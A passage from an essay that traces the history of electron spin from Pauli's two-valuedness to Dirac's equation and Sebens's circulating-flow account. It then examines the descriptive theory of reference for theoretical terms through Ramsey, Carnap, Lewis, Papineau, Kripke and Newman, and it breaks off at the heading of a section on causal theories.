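Wolfgang Pauli found a flaw in Landé's explanation of the spectra. In a heavy atom, the inner electrons move so fast that relativity noticeably increases their mass, which changes the ratio *e/2mc*. If the core caused the anomalous splitting, the pattern should therefore depend on nuclear charge and differ between heavy and light alkali metals. Spectroscopists had seen no such difference. Pauli concluded that the core of an alkali atom contributes no magnetism and that the doubling comes from the outer electron.

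In December 1924 Pauli proposed that the electron has a two-valuedness that classical physics cannot describe. He gave each electron a fourth quantum number with two possible values. A month later he added the exclusion principle, which states that no two electrons in an atom can share all four quantum numbers. For a given value *n* of the main quantum number, the other two orbital numbers can combine in *n*² ways. The fourth number doubles this to 2*n*², which gives 2, 8, 18 and 32, the numbers of electrons that fill the successive shells of an atom. The two-valuedness therefore helped explain the periodic table as well as the doublets.

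Pauli declined to say what property the two values described, because he distrusted mechanical pictures of the atom. His term "two-valuedness" was a placeholder that implied even less than Johannsen's "something" in the gametes, since it did not imply that the electron contained anything. Uhlenbeck recalled that the argument was so formal that it seemed "like abracadabra" to him.

### Supplying the picture

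Ralph Kronig, a young physicist with a doctorate from Columbia University, was the first to work out the idea of a rotating electron in detail. He learned of Pauli's proposal while visiting Landé in Tübingen early in 1925. He supposed that the electron turns on its axis in one of two directions, with angular momentum ħ/2 and a magnetic moment twice as large as the classical ratio allows. These assumptions let him explain how the doublets widen with increasing nuclear charge. Pauli told him that the idea "is indeed very clever but of course has nothing to do with reality", according to Leiden University's *Discovery of electron spin*. Kronig did not publish the idea.

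That summer in the Netherlands, Ehrenfest asked his student Samuel Goudsmit, already an expert on spectra, to teach the subject to George Uhlenbeck, who had just spent three years as a tutor in Rome. Uhlenbeck was puzzled that hydrogen had its own theory, so Goudsmit worked out what its energy levels would be if it behaved like an alkali metal. The energies were the same as in Sommerfeld's theory, but the allowed jumps between levels were different. This difference explained a strong line of ionized helium that Friedrich Paschen had observed but Sommerfeld's theory forbade.

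When Goudsmit explained Pauli's four quantum numbers, Uhlenbeck reasoned that each corresponded to a degree of freedom, an independent way in which the electron could move. Three accounted for its motion through space, so the fourth must mean that the electron also rotates. Goudsmit recalled in *The discovery of the electron spin* that he had to ask what a degree of freedom was, but he saw at once that the idea fitted the spectra. The two lines of a doublet came from the two ways an electron could rotate relative to its orbit, and the odd magnetism that Landé had attributed to the core now belonged to the electron.

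In a cautious letter to *Naturwissenschaften* dated 17 October 1925, Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit assigned the fourth quantum number to the electron's "own rotation" (*eigene Rotation*) and wrote that the details would depend on how one modelled the electron. In any model, the ratio of magnetic moment to angular momentum had to be twice as large for the rotation as for the orbit, and the different orientations of the rotation had to account for the spectral doublets. The English word came with their second letter, "Spinning Electrons and the Structure of Spectra", published in *Nature* in February 1926.

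Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit were not the first to suggest that electrons rotate. Arthur Compton did so in 1921, for reasons Goudsmit considered wrong, and E. H. Kennard followed with somewhat better ones. Goudsmit argued that even Kronig lacked the evidence that later persuaded people, such as the new scheme for hydrogen.

### Faster than light

Ehrenfest arranged for Uhlenbeck to discuss the idea with Hendrik Lorentz, the leading Dutch physicist of the older generation. Lorentz thought about it for a week, then came back with a stack of calculations and objected to the idea.

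The size of the electron was not known, but physicists had an estimate. The electric field of a charged ball contains energy, and a smaller ball has more of it. If all of the electron's mass comes from this energy, by Einstein's *E = mc*², the radius must be about

$$r=\frac{e^2}{mc^2}\approx 2.8\times10^{-13}\ \text{cm}$$

This is called the classical electron radius. A uniform solid ball whose equator moves at speed *v* has angular momentum (2/5)*mvr*. Setting this equal to ħ/2 gives

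$$v=\frac{5\hbar}{4mr}=\frac{5}{4}\,\frac{\hbar c}{e^2}\,c\approx\frac{5}{4}\times137\,c\approx171\,c$$

For a solid ball of the electron's estimated radius to have an angular momentum of ħ/2, its surface would have to move at about 170 times the speed of light, which relativity forbids. Keeping the surface at or below the speed of light would require a radius of at least 5ħ/(4*mc*), or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ centimetres, which is 170 times the estimate.

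Uhlenbeck remembered Lorentz's figure as about ten times the speed of light, which also rules out the rotating ball. Lorentz had also pointed out that such a strong magnet has a great deal of energy in its magnetic field. The electron's radius would have to be at least ten times larger to keep its mass at the measured value. A hollow shell that size would turn at about ten times the speed of light, so Uhlenbeck may have combined two results in his memory.

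Uhlenbeck told Ehrenfest that the idea was nonsense and that he and Goudsmit should not publish the letter. Ehrenfest had already sent it off, and said, "You are both young enough to be able to afford a stupidity!" Goudsmit did not remember this episode, only Ehrenfest telling him that he had no reputation yet and so nothing to lose.

Lorentz had shown that no ordinary ball of that size could have the required angular momentum, but this did not prove that the electron lacked it. Bohr was among those who recognized this distinction. When Uhlenbeck mentioned the calculations to him in December 1925, Bohr answered that they raised "just classical difficulties" that would disappear in a proper quantum theory. He wrote to Ehrenfest that he now travelled as a prophet of the "electron-magnet gospel".

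### The wrong factor of two

Bohr took another problem more seriously, a factor of two in the spacing between the two lines of a doublet. Werner Heisenberg had written to Goudsmit in November to praise the idea and ask how he and Uhlenbeck had got rid of this factor. They had no answer because they had never calculated the spacing.

Einstein gave them the essential hint that, seen from the electron, the charged core of the atom moves past and so produces a magnetic field. The field's strength is about *Ev/c*, where *E* is the core's electric field at the electron and *v* is the electron's speed. The electron is also a magnet, so its energy depends on whether it points along this field or against it, and the difference between the two energies is the doublet splitting. The calculation gave the right formula, except that the predicted splitting was twice the observed one. This discrepancy was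 separate from the electron's unexpectedly strong magnetism, which was needed to explain the spectra.

Llewellyn Thomas, a young physicist in Copenhagen, found the error early in 1926. A spinning magnet in a magnetic field does not simply swing into line with the field. Its axis circles around the direction of the field, like the axis of a tilted top, and this motion is called precession. For an electron with the doubled magnetic moment, the rate of precession is

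$$\omega_{\text{field}}=\frac{e}{mc}\cdot\frac{Ev}{c}=\frac{eEv}{mc^2}$$

and the energy difference between the two orientations is ħ times this rate. But the calculation treats the electron as if it were moving in a straight line, while in fact its direction is always changing. In relativity, two successive changes of velocity in different directions also produce a small rotation. A set of axes that travels with the electron around its orbit therefore turns slowly relative to the laboratory, even though no force twists it. For an electron with acceleration *a* = *eE/m*, the rate of this turning is

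$$\omega_{\text{Thomas}}=\frac{av}{2c^2}=\frac{eEv}{2mc^2}$$

This is exactly half the first rate and is in the opposite direction. Subtracting it halves the precession and therefore the splitting, which then agrees with the spectra.

Even experts on relativity were surprised, because they expected its effects on a slow electron to be tiny. The effect Thomas found is tiny compared with the orbital motion, but so is the doublet splitting. Pauli was still calling the spinning electron an "erroneous teaching". Goudsmit had failed to explain Thomas's argument to him because Goudsmit did not really understand it. Pauli withdrew his objections once he saw Thomas's work. Many years later he told Uhlenbeck that he blamed himself for discouraging Kronig.

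### What replaced the rotating ball

Physicists now had good reason to believe that the electron has angular momentum ħ/2 and no acceptable picture of how. In 1927 Pauli showed how to do without one. In the new wave mechanics of Erwin Schrödinger, an electron has a wave function, which assigns a complex number to every point in space. The square of the number's size gives the probability of finding the electron there. Pauli used two numbers at each point:

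$$\psi=\begin{pmatrix}\psi_\uparrow\\ \psi_\downarrow\end{pmatrix}$$

The upper number gives the probability of finding the electron at that point with its spin up along a chosen axis, and the lower number gives the probability of finding it with its spin down. Three 2 × 2 matrices, one for each direction in space, represent the components of the spin:

$$S_x=\frac{\hbar}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad S_y=\frac{\hbar}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&-i\\i&0\end{pmatrix}\quad S_z=\frac{\hbar}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

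A measurement of the electron's spin along any direction can give only +ħ/2 or −ħ/2. The spin matrices follow the same algebraic rules as the components of orbital angular momentum (for example, *S*ₓ*S*ᵧ − *S*ᵧ*S*ₓ = *i*ħ*S*𝓏), which is the mathematical reason for calling spin an angular momentum.

Pauli's pair of numbers also behaves unlike any rotating ball. Rotating the electron through 360 degrees changes the sign of both numbers, and only a second full turn restores their original values. In quantum mechanics, a body that moves or turns in the ordinary sense can have angular momentum only in whole multiples of ħ. The electron's half unit requires this sign change. Pauli's mathematics now included the two-valuedness he had refused to picture, but he still had to assume the electron's doubled magnetism rather than derive it.

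Paul Dirac removed this last assumption in 1928, when he looked for a wave equation that would fit relativity. Relativity relates energy to momentum by *E*² = *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴, and Dirac wanted an equation in which the energy itself appeared, not its square. He wrote

$$E=c\,(\alpha_xp_x+\alpha_yp_y+\alpha_zp_z)+\beta mc^2$$

and asked what the α's and β must be for the square of this expression to give the relativistic formula. Ordinary numbers do not work, because the cross terms do not cancel. Matrices do, if they have at least four rows and four columns, so the wave function must have four components. For a slow electron, two of the four are very small, and the other two are Pauli's pair. In a magnetic field the equation then reduces to Schrödinger's equation with one extra term in the energy:

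$$\frac{e}{mc}\,\mathbf{S}\cdot\mathbf{B}$$

This is the energy of a magnet whose moment is *e/mc* times its angular momentum, which is twice the ratio for orbital motion. Dirac therefore derived *g* = 2 without assuming anything about how mass or charge is arranged inside the electron.

His equation also connects spin with ordinary angular momentum. For a free electron, the orbital part **L** and the spin part **S** do not stay constant separately. They change at the rates

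$$\frac{d\mathbf{L}}{dt}=c\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}\times\mathbf{p}\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{S}}{dt}=-c\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}\times\mathbf{p}$$

so whatever one gains, the other loses. Only the sum **L** + **S** is conserved. If **S** were merely a label with two values, leaving it out of the total would do no harm. The exchange can even involve visible objects. When an experimenter reverses the magnetization of a hanging iron rod, the rod begins to turn, because it takes up the angular momentum that the electrons' spins have lost.

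Later measurements showed that *g* is slightly more than 2. In the 1980s Hans Dehmelt's group in Seattle held single electrons in a trap and found *g*/2 = 1.0011596522. The theoretical value Pakvasa quotes agrees to within about three parts in ten billion. The extra 0.1% comes from the electron's interaction with the quantized electromagnetic field, which Dirac's equation leaves out. Bohr and Pauli had argued in 1927 that no experiment could ever measure a free electron's magnetic moment and that the concept was meaningless. They reasoned that the magnet's force on the electron's charge would blur any splitting of a beam. Dehmelt avoided this problem by measuring frequencies instead of deflections.

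### A second reading of the two spots

In 1925 physicists still took the two spots of silver in Stern and Gerlach's experiment as proof of quantized orbits. The letter on the rotating electron was about spectra, and physicists took another two years to connect the spots with the electron's spin.

T. E. Phipps and J. B. Taylor in Illinois repeated the experiment in 1927 with hydrogen atoms, which also split into two beams. According to Schrödinger's equation, the electron in a hydrogen atom's lowest state has no orbital angular momentum. The atom should therefore be spherical, which R. G. J. Fraser in Aberdeen confirmed the same year. An atom with no orbital angular momentum has no orbital magnetism for the magnet to act on, so the splitting had to come from the spin of the single electron. The splitting of silver also came from the spin of one electron, because silver's inner electrons form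 closed shells and its single outer electron has no orbital angular momentum.

Stern and Gerlach had therefore detected electron spin three years before anyone published a successful theory of it. They didn't recognize it because of two coincidences. The beam split in two because spin ½ has two orientations, but the older theory also predicted two beams, since it treated the middle orientation of an orbit as unstable. The electron's magnetic moment also matched that theory. Half a unit of angular momentum with twice the ordinary magnetism per unit gives one Bohr magneton, the same as an orbit with one full unit and ordinary magnetism.

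### Does anything rotate?

Most textbooks teach that the electron has angular momentum although nothing in it rotates. Lorentz's calculation supports this, and a point electron could not rotate either, because it would have no parts away from its centre to carry angular momentum around it. The electron's spin is also half a unit, whereas ordinary rotation produces only whole units. On this view, angular momentum is whatever quantity is conserved because the laws of physics are the same in every direction. Spin is part of that quantity because rotating the electron mixes the components of its wave function, which does not require anything inside the electron to turn.

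The main objection is that this leaves physics with two kinds of angular momentum, one from the motion of mass around an axis and one intrinsic to the electron, even though each can be converted into the other.

Hans Ohanian argued in *What is spin* (1986) that there is only one kind. He drew on a calculation that Frederik Belinfante had published in 1939. Dirac's ψ fills a region of space, and Belinfante's method gives the momentum at every point in that region. For an electron at rest, the momentum density is

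$$\mathbf{G}=\frac{\hbar}{4}\,\nabla\times(\psi^\dagger\boldsymbol{\sigma}\psi)$$

where **σ** stands for the spin matrices. The symbol ∇× (the curl) means that the momentum runs in closed loops. It adds up to zero, so the electron as a whole goes nowhere, but the circulation has angular momentum. Ohanian concluded that spin is a circulating flow of energy in the electron's wave field, and that the magnetic moment is a circulating flow of charge.

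Sebens (2018), in *How Electrons Spin*, used this flow to answer Lorentz's objection. His main example is an electron at rest whose mass and charge form a fuzzy ball of width *d*, densest at the centre. At a distance *r* from the axis, the mass circulates at speed

$$v_{\text{mass}}=\frac{\hbar r}{2md^2}$$

The angular momentum is the average of *mrv* over the ball, which equals ħ/(2*d*²) times the average of *r*². For this shape the average of *r*² is *d*², so the angular momentum is ħ/2 whatever the ball's width. In a ball about as wide as an atom (*d* = 10⁻⁸ centimetres), the mass at distance *d* moves at about 0.2% of the speed of light.

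The charge circulates at ħ*r*/*md*², exactly twice the speed of the mass. According to Sebens, this is why the electron's magnetism is twice what the classical ratio *e/2mc* gives. That ratio applies when mass and charge move together, and he points out that they need not. In a pipe carrying heavy neutral particles and light charged ones, for example, the charge can flow faster than the mass.

This simple form of the account fails in two ways. The formula gives speeds faster than light far from the axis, and another current in the example exactly cancels the flow of charge, so the electron would not be a magnet. Sebens attributes both problems to the fuzzy ball being a mixture of two kinds of wave. In quantum field theory, which treats particles as excitations of fields, only one kind belongs to electrons. The other belongs to positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Once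 he removes the positron waves, the cancelling current becomes negligible.

The remaining waves also cannot form a ball much smaller than ħ/*mc*, about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ centimetres, which is 137 times the classical electron radius. Lorentz's formula gives a speed of 1.25*c* for a solid ball of radius ħ/*mc*, so a ball with a radius a quarter larger would not have to rotate faster than light. The charge cannot exceed the speed of light at any size, because of how its velocity is defined. For the mass, Sebens relies on the minimum size, which is a weaker guarantee.

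Sebens took the idea further in *The Fundamentality of Fields* (2022). He counts it as one advantage of treating electrons as fields that angular momentum would always come from a flow of energy and magnetic moments from a flow of charge, though he does not claim to have shown that electrons are fields. This would remove the textbook's second kind of angular momentum, but only if ψ is a physical field with mass and charge spread through space. If the electron is a point particle, ψ describes where one might find it, and the flow is a flow of probability.

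The mathematical physicist Peter Woit dismissed the proposal in a blog post, *The Mystery of Spin*. He argued that spin already appears in the quantum theory of a single particle and does not depend on quantum field theory, which is correct, as Pauli's work of 1927 shows. But Sebens is trying to explain what spin consists of, and its appearance in the simpler theory does not answer that question.

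Another difficulty is that the formula for **G** depends on a choice. The laws of physics fix the total momentum and angular momentum of Dirac's field, but not how they are distributed in space. The canonical distribution, one standard choice, has a density of spin at each point in addition to the flow of momentum. *On the structure of the energy-momentum and the spin currents* explains that Belinfante's method moves this spin into the flow, leaving no separate spin current. A critic can therefore say that the circulation comes from the choice of formula. Ohanian (2009), in *Comment on "A 'local observables' method for wave mechanics"*, acknowledged that with a different choice one must add a spin density "by hand", and that some physicists strongly prefer this. They want the spin density as the source of torsion, a twisting of spacetime.

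The choice between the canonical and Belinfante distributions of Dirac's field might have physical consequences. In *Thermodynamical inequivalence of quantum stress-energy and spin tensors*, Becattini and Tinti (2011) studied a large rotating system in thermal equilibrium and found that the two distributions, which are normally interchangeable, are not equivalent once one takes the second law of thermodynamics into account. If so, an experiment could in principle favour one of them, which would strengthen or weaken the case for Ohanian's picture.

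Other physicists have described the electron as a point that circles but does not turn on its own axis. David Bohm and Basil Hiley treated it as a particle that the Dirac wave guides along a definite path, and attributed the magnetic moment to the particle's circulating motion. In David Hestenes's version, the point always moves at the speed of light in tiny loops. Hestenes had to change the standard equations to get this, and he has proposed experiments that could detect the difference.

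In a 2008 paper whose title quotes Pauli's phrase about a two-valuedness that cannot be described classically, Domenico Giulini asked whether a classical charged body could have the electron's mass, charge, angular momentum and magnetic moment without violating relativity. The usual argument against this treats the body as a rigid ball and ignores the stresses that hold a spinning charged surface together. Giulini found that these stresses matter a great deal, and that only an exact solution, which no one had yet produced, could settle whether such a body contradicts relativity, so Pauli's successors may have dismissed the classical electron too quickly.

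Even a successful classical model would not explain Stern and Gerlach's two spots. A classical spinning magnet can point in any direction, so a beam of them would leave a smear. In a classical description, the axis of the circulating flow can also point anywhere. The flow's angular momentum is ħ/2 only because Sebens takes the ball to contain exactly one electron's charge, and a classical field could contain any amount. The flow may explain what the electron's angular momentum consists of, but quantum theory is still needed to explain why a measurement finds only two values.

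## Can a description settle what such a term refers to?

If "spin" had to fit the description "the rotation of a tiny rigid ball", it would refer to nothing, because the surface of such a ball would have to move faster than light. Pauli's description mentioned only a property of the electron with two possible values, and electrons do have such a property. On the descriptive theory, what a term refers to, if anything, therefore depends on which description goes with it. The philosophers Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis worked out an exact way to obtain that description from a scientific theory.

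### From a theory to a description

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares a scientist who introduces new terms with a detective who reconstructs a crime. The detective tells a story about three people, X, Y and Z, whom the listeners know only through the story. The story would explain the crime just as well if the detective left out the names and began with "there are three people who...". If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, Lewis calls these three a realization of the detective's theory.

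Ramsey had treated scientific theories this way in 1929. Write *T*(*t*, *o*) for a theory, where *t* is its new term and *o* stands for all the words that people understood beforehand. Then replace *t* with a variable and put "there is something such that" in front, which logicians write as ∃:

$$\exists x\,T(x,o)$$

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. It means that something plays the role the theory gives to *t*, without specifying what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), a theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary. Replacing one with the other therefore loses no predictions.

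But Ramsey's form makes it hard to make separate claims about *t*. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose later sentences make sense only as part of the story. Suppose one physicist adds that *t* is heavy and another denies it. In Ramsey's form, their claims become "something plays the role and is heavy" and "something plays the role and is not heavy". Both can be true if two things play the role, one heavy and one not. The physicists need a name if they are to contradict each other.

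Carnap put the name back with a conditional:

$$\exists x\,T(x,o)\rightarrow T(t,o)$$

The conditional means that if anything plays the role, *t* does. Carnap wanted to separate a theory's factual claims from the sentences that only give its terms their meaning, as "bachelors are unmarried" does for "bachelor". He had long found this difficult. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* quotes him recalling that he had thought perhaps only truths of logic would count as true by meaning among sentences with no observation terms. His solution, presented in a 1959 lecture in Santa Barbara, was to treat the Ramsey sentence as the factual part of the theory and the conditional as the part that gives meaning. Together they are equivalent to the original theory.

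The conditional works well when exactly one thing plays the role. If nothing does, the conditional is true whatever *t* means, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks how it could then establish a meaning for *t*. If several things play the role, the conditional implies that *t* is one of them but doesn't settle which. Carnap accepted this, and in 1961 he defined *t* as *some* x that satisfies the theory, with no rule for choosing among the candidates.

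Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, changed "some" to "the":

$$t=\iota x\,T(x,o)$$

The symbol ι means "the one and only". If exactly one thing plays the role, *t* names it. If nothing does, or more than one thing does, *t* names nothing. For a theory with several new terms, there must be exactly one set of things that together fit the theory, as Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the detective's story.

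Lewis's rule for too many candidates is open to dispute. He thought that scientists reasonably hope their theories are true of only one set of things, and that we seem to understand the terms of a true theory without choosing arbitrarily among candidates. But he regarded the rule as a hypothesis about how people use words, which could be tested by asking what they would say if they learned that two different things fitted a theory equally well. Lewis is right about the theory's terms if people would then call the theory false, and Carnap is right if they would still call it true. Lewis admitted that people might not know what to say, in which case his account and Carnap's would be rival proposals for tidying up the language. In *Defining theoretical terms*, Balcarras (2026) defends Lewis's requirement of a unique fit but argues for changing the logic behind it.

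### The method applied to peas

A breeder around 1900 could have summed up Mendel's results on seed shape in three sentences with two new terms, R and W:

1. Every pea seed contains two things, one from the egg cell and one from the pollen cell, and each of them is either an R or a W.
2. When the seed grows into a plant, each of the plant's own egg cells and pollen cells receives exactly one of the two, with equal chances for either.
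3. Having at least one R causes a seed to be round, and having two Ws causes it to be wrinkled.

Everything else in these sentences, including "contains" and "causes", belongs to the old vocabulary. The Ramsey sentence begins with "there are two kinds of thing, *x* and *y*, such that" and replaces R with *x* and W with *y* throughout. Mendel's ratio still follows from this sentence. A hybrid has one *x* and one *y*, so half of its egg cells and half of its pollen cells contain a *y*. A quarter of its seeds therefore receive two *y*s and are wrinkled.

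By Lewis's definition, R and W are the only pair of kinds that fits all three sentences, though the breeder would have had no idea what they were. Molecular biologists later found two forms of the starch-enzyme gene in peas. If these are the only pair that fits, R is the working form and W is the form with extra bases.

The statement "R is the working form of the gene" follows from the definition of R together with the biologists' findings, so no one has to assume it separately. In Lewis's example, physiologists might define a hormone as the substance that certain cells secrete and that regulates certain reactions. When biochemists later find that only one substance fits this definition, they have found out what the hormone is. To do so, they must rule out other substances, for instance by showing that the gland secretes nothing else. Oswald Avery's group could not quite rule out substances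 other than DNA.

Strictly, more than one pair of kinds fits the breeder's theory. A stretch of DNA that includes the starch gene and ten more bases at each end is inherited in the same way as the gene and also makes the difference between round and wrinkled seeds. Under Lewis's definition, R and W would then name nothing. The breeder could add that R and W are the smallest things that fit, but this might pick out only the place in the gene where they differ and leave out the rest. A better solution is to allow only natural kinds, such as genes, as candidates, which rules out a gene with arbitrary neighbouring bases attached.

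It is also possible that nothing fits the description exactly. If even one egg cell receives both things, as happened with the X chromosomes in Calvin Bridges's exceptional flies, the second sentence is false, and R and W again name nothing.

### How close does the fit have to be?

One abnormal egg cell clearly would not show that the breeder's terms referred to nothing. Lewis therefore allows a term to name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, as long as it comes near enough. He suggests replacing the theory *T* with a slightly weaker theory *T*′, which is true of exactly the things that nearly fit *T*. For the peas, *T*′ would be the theory that egg cells *almost always* receive exactly one of R and W. *T*′ then defines R and W, and the claim that there are no exceptions becomes an ordinary hypothesis about them. If that hypothesis is false, the terms can still refer.

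Lewis does not specify how near is near enough, or which parts of a theory can be wrong. Biologists have never listed the sentences that define "gene", and it is hard to see what would make one such list correct. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that they usually do not need a list. On his account, some assumptions about a thing definitely belong to the definition of its term, some definitely do not, and for the rest there is no fact of the matter. Where one draws the line can matter, because a definition with too few assumptions will fit several things and one with too many will fit nothing. But if the assumptions that definitely belong pick out a single thing, and that thing also satisfies all the unsettled ones, the term refers to it wherever one draws the line.

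Suppose the breeder's three sentences, with "almost always" added, are definitely part of the definition of R and W, but it is unsettled whether "R and W are parts of chromosomes" is also part of it. The two forms of the starch gene fit all four sentences, so two biologists who disagree about whether the fourth belongs to the definition are still talking about the same things.

Papineau also describes how one might sort assumptions into these groups by asking people what they would say if an assumption proved false. If they answer that the thing would then not exist, the assumption is part of the definition. If they answer that they had been wrong about the thing, it is not part of the definition, and if they are unsure, it belongs to the doubtful group.

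The vagueness does matter for some terms. Papineau discusses "belief", which many philosophers take to get its meaning from everyday assumptions about the mind. Some models of the mind as a network of simple connected units suggest that no mental state has the internal causal structure that people widely assume beliefs have. If that structure is part of the definition, these models imply that there are no beliefs. If it is not, they imply only that people were mistaken about what beliefs are like. Papineau thinks neither answer is correct as things stand, and he recommends making the definition of such a term more precise.

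### Words that name nothing

The descriptive theory easily explains how people can understand a term long before anyone finds its referent. They need only understand the role the referent is supposed to play, which is described in words they already know. Papineau points to terms such as "neutrino", "positron" and "quark", which physicists introduced for hypothetical particles before any experiment had detected them. The physicists had no sample to point at, but they could state what a neutrino was supposed to do and work out how to look for one.

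This account also explains how a term can fail to refer. No substance comes close to doing what chemists thought phlogiston did, so the word names nothing. Hilary Putnam had objected that, on Carnap's view, the terms of a theory with false consequences would have no interpretation at all, although we ordinarily call such a theory wrong rather than senseless. Lewis answered that terms like "phlogiston" still have a sense, because their definitions determine what they would name if the theory were true.

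Lewis wanted the definition of "phlogiston" to be true even though both sides of the equation name nothing, so he adopted an unusual logic in which an identity between two empty names is always true. By this rule, it is also true that phlogiston is Santa Claus. Balcarras considers the rule implausible and argues that Lewis's account works better in a weaker logic.

### Ignorance and error

Saul Kripke raised the best-known objections to the descriptive theory in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. His main examples were people's names. Many people who use the name "Richard Feynman" know only that he was a famous physicist. This description fits dozens of people, yet they still refer to Feynman. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but in his argument from error, Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it.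 If all a speaker believes about Gödel is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, the description fits Schmidt, but the speaker is still referring to Gödel and has a false belief about him.

Both problems arise for scientific terms. A schoolchild who thinks of a gene as "something you get from your parents" has a description that also fits money or an infection. William Bateson was an expert but believed that a recessive character appears when a factor is absent, which is false of wrinkled peas. It seems wrong to conclude that the child and Bateson never referred to genes or factors.

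A defender can answer the argument from ignorance by pointing out that Lewis's description comes from the theory that introduced the term. Individual speakers don't need to know the theory as long as they intend to use the word as the experts do. But the experts cannot all defer to one another, so somebody must have had a description that picks out the right thing. Kripke accepted that this sometimes happens, and thought that "Jack the Ripper" may refer to whoever committed most of a certain series of murders. Raatikainen argues that "phlogiston" is the same sort of term and that new theoretical terms can be too, so Kripke's objections to the descriptive theory of ordinary names do not automatically apply to them.

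The argument from error is harder to answer, because the people who introduce a term are often wrong about the thing it refers to. Lewis's allowance for near fits and Papineau's vague definitions deal with small mistakes. Bateson's mistake causes no trouble if "whatever makes two gametes differ in the characters they pass on" is the core of his description and the theory of absence is an extra. But this reply depends on separating the core from the rest without knowing which parts will survive. If we always choose the parts that later turned out to be true, the descriptive theory cannot fail and explains nothing.

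Kripke also argued that because Aristotle might never have studied with Plato, "Aristotle" cannot just mean "Plato's most famous student". Similarly, the starch gene might have had no effect on the shape of peas. Yet if R is by definition whatever makes peas round, it seems that R had to make them round. Lewis replied that "R might not have made peas round" is ambiguous. "R" can mean whatever plays the role in the imagined situation, or it can mean the thing that actually plays the role, which might not have done so. Papineau prefers the second reading for theoretical terms. *Naming Without Necessity* (Sabbarton-Leary, 2010) goes further, presenting a descriptive theory of natural kind terms that its author claims avoids all the standard objections. He argues that scientists use such terms to classify things and communicate descriptive information about them, so empirical discoveries lead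 scientists to revise what the terms mean.

### When the theory changes

If a theory gives its terms their meaning, replacing the theory seems to change what they mean. The philosophers of science Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn made this argument in 1962 and drew conclusions from it that alarmed many of their colleagues. Hoefer and Martí, in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, cite Kuhn's claim that "mass" refers to one property in Newton's physics and a different one in Einstein's. If so, the two theories do not disagree about mass, because they use the word for different properties. Raatikainen explains that it would then make no sense to call the later theory closer to the truth.

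Putnam used the term "electron" in Bohr's early theory of the atom to show how quickly this view leads to trouble. If Bohr was not referring to what physicists now call electrons, then according to present physics he was not referring to anything. Future physicists could conclude the same about everyone who talks about electrons today.

Papineau replies that people can stop believing a theory without changing the meaning of its terms. A chemist who stops believing in phlogiston still means by "phlogiston" what chemists meant before, and needs that meaning to deny that phlogiston exists. Papineau traces the opposite view to the idea that a term's meaning consists of the observations that lead people to apply it. If that were so, a chemist who no longer blames phlogiston when a candle goes out would have to mean something new by the word. On Ramsey's and Lewis's account, the chemist has only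 changed his mind about whether phlogiston exists.

This reply keeps the meaning of "phlogiston" constant, but it does not show that Bohr's term "electron" referred to anything. Bohr believed that electrons travel around the nucleus in definite orbits, which nothing does. If the orbits are part of the definition, "electron" has kept its meaning but has never had a referent.

Lewis considered two ways to handle revisions to a theory. If scientists always define a term by the current version of the theory, its meaning changes unnoticed whenever they correct a measurement. Two physicists who disagree about the exact value of a constant would also mean different things by their terms. If the original version continues to define the term, its meaning stays the same, and it can still refer to something that nearly fits that version after the details have changed. But then a historian of physics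 knows more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does, and everybody could be ignorant of what a common word means. Lewis hoped the truth lay somewhere in between, but said he did not know what an intermediate position would look like.

Papineau's vague definitions offer a partial answer. If the definition of "electron" definitely includes the role of electrons in electric currents and chemical bonds, but not their orbits, then Bohr and his successors were talking about the same particles. Whether this holds for a particular term depends on its history, because the descriptive theory doesn't guarantee that successive theories will have enough in common.

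### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that some descriptions are too easy to satisfy. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning the pattern of relations among the things in it. Newman objected that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has the right number of members. Suppose someone claims that some relation arranges five objects in a line. Listing the objects makes this true, because "comes earlier in the list" is such a relation. The claim therefore implies nothing about the objects except that there are five of them.

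The breeder's theory faces the same objection if too many of its words are replaced with variables. If "contains", "receives" and "causes" all become variables, the only words left are those for what a breeder can see, such as "round", "wrinkled" and "seed". Someone could then list two coins from a jar for every seed, labelling the coins *x* or *y* so that each round seed has at least one *x* and each wrinkled seed has two *y*s. Another list could match each coin to a coin of the parent plant. As long as the seeds occur in Mendel's ratios and there are enough coins, some set of lists like these will make the Ramsey sentence true, with coins in place of R and W.

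Lewis's method has a defence against this, because his old vocabulary can include any word that people already understand, not only words for what they can observe. If "contains" and "causes" keep their usual meanings, the coins no longer fit, since they are not inside the peas and do not make them round. Lewis made the same point against John Winnie, who had published a proof in 1967 that a scientific theory always fits more than one set of things. Winnie's alternatives depended on letting words such as "bigger than" change their meaning when applied to unobserved things, and Lewis saw no reason to allow that. Papineau adds that the old vocabulary must include words for physical links, such as "causes", because general statements about what goes with what will always have unintended interpretations.

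Keeping these words does not remove every unwanted candidate. The starch gene with ten extra bases at each end is also inside the pea and makes a difference to its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with quantities such as temperature. Physicists have measured the temperature of relatively few objects, so the evidence is compatible with many different assignments of temperatures to all the others. Following a suggestion Lewis made in 1984, Gerhard Schurz proposes to count only natural kinds and properties as possible referents, and Papineau accepts this restriction. With it, the descriptive theory can meet Newman's objection, but what R refers to then depends on both the breeder's description and where the natural divisions in the world lie, which the breeder may know nothing about.

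The defence also depends on words like "causes" already referring to something. Lewis requires only that people have "somehow come to understand" the old words, and does not explain how. One can define each new term using older ones, but the process has to start with some words that got their referents in another way.

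## Can a causal link settle it instead?

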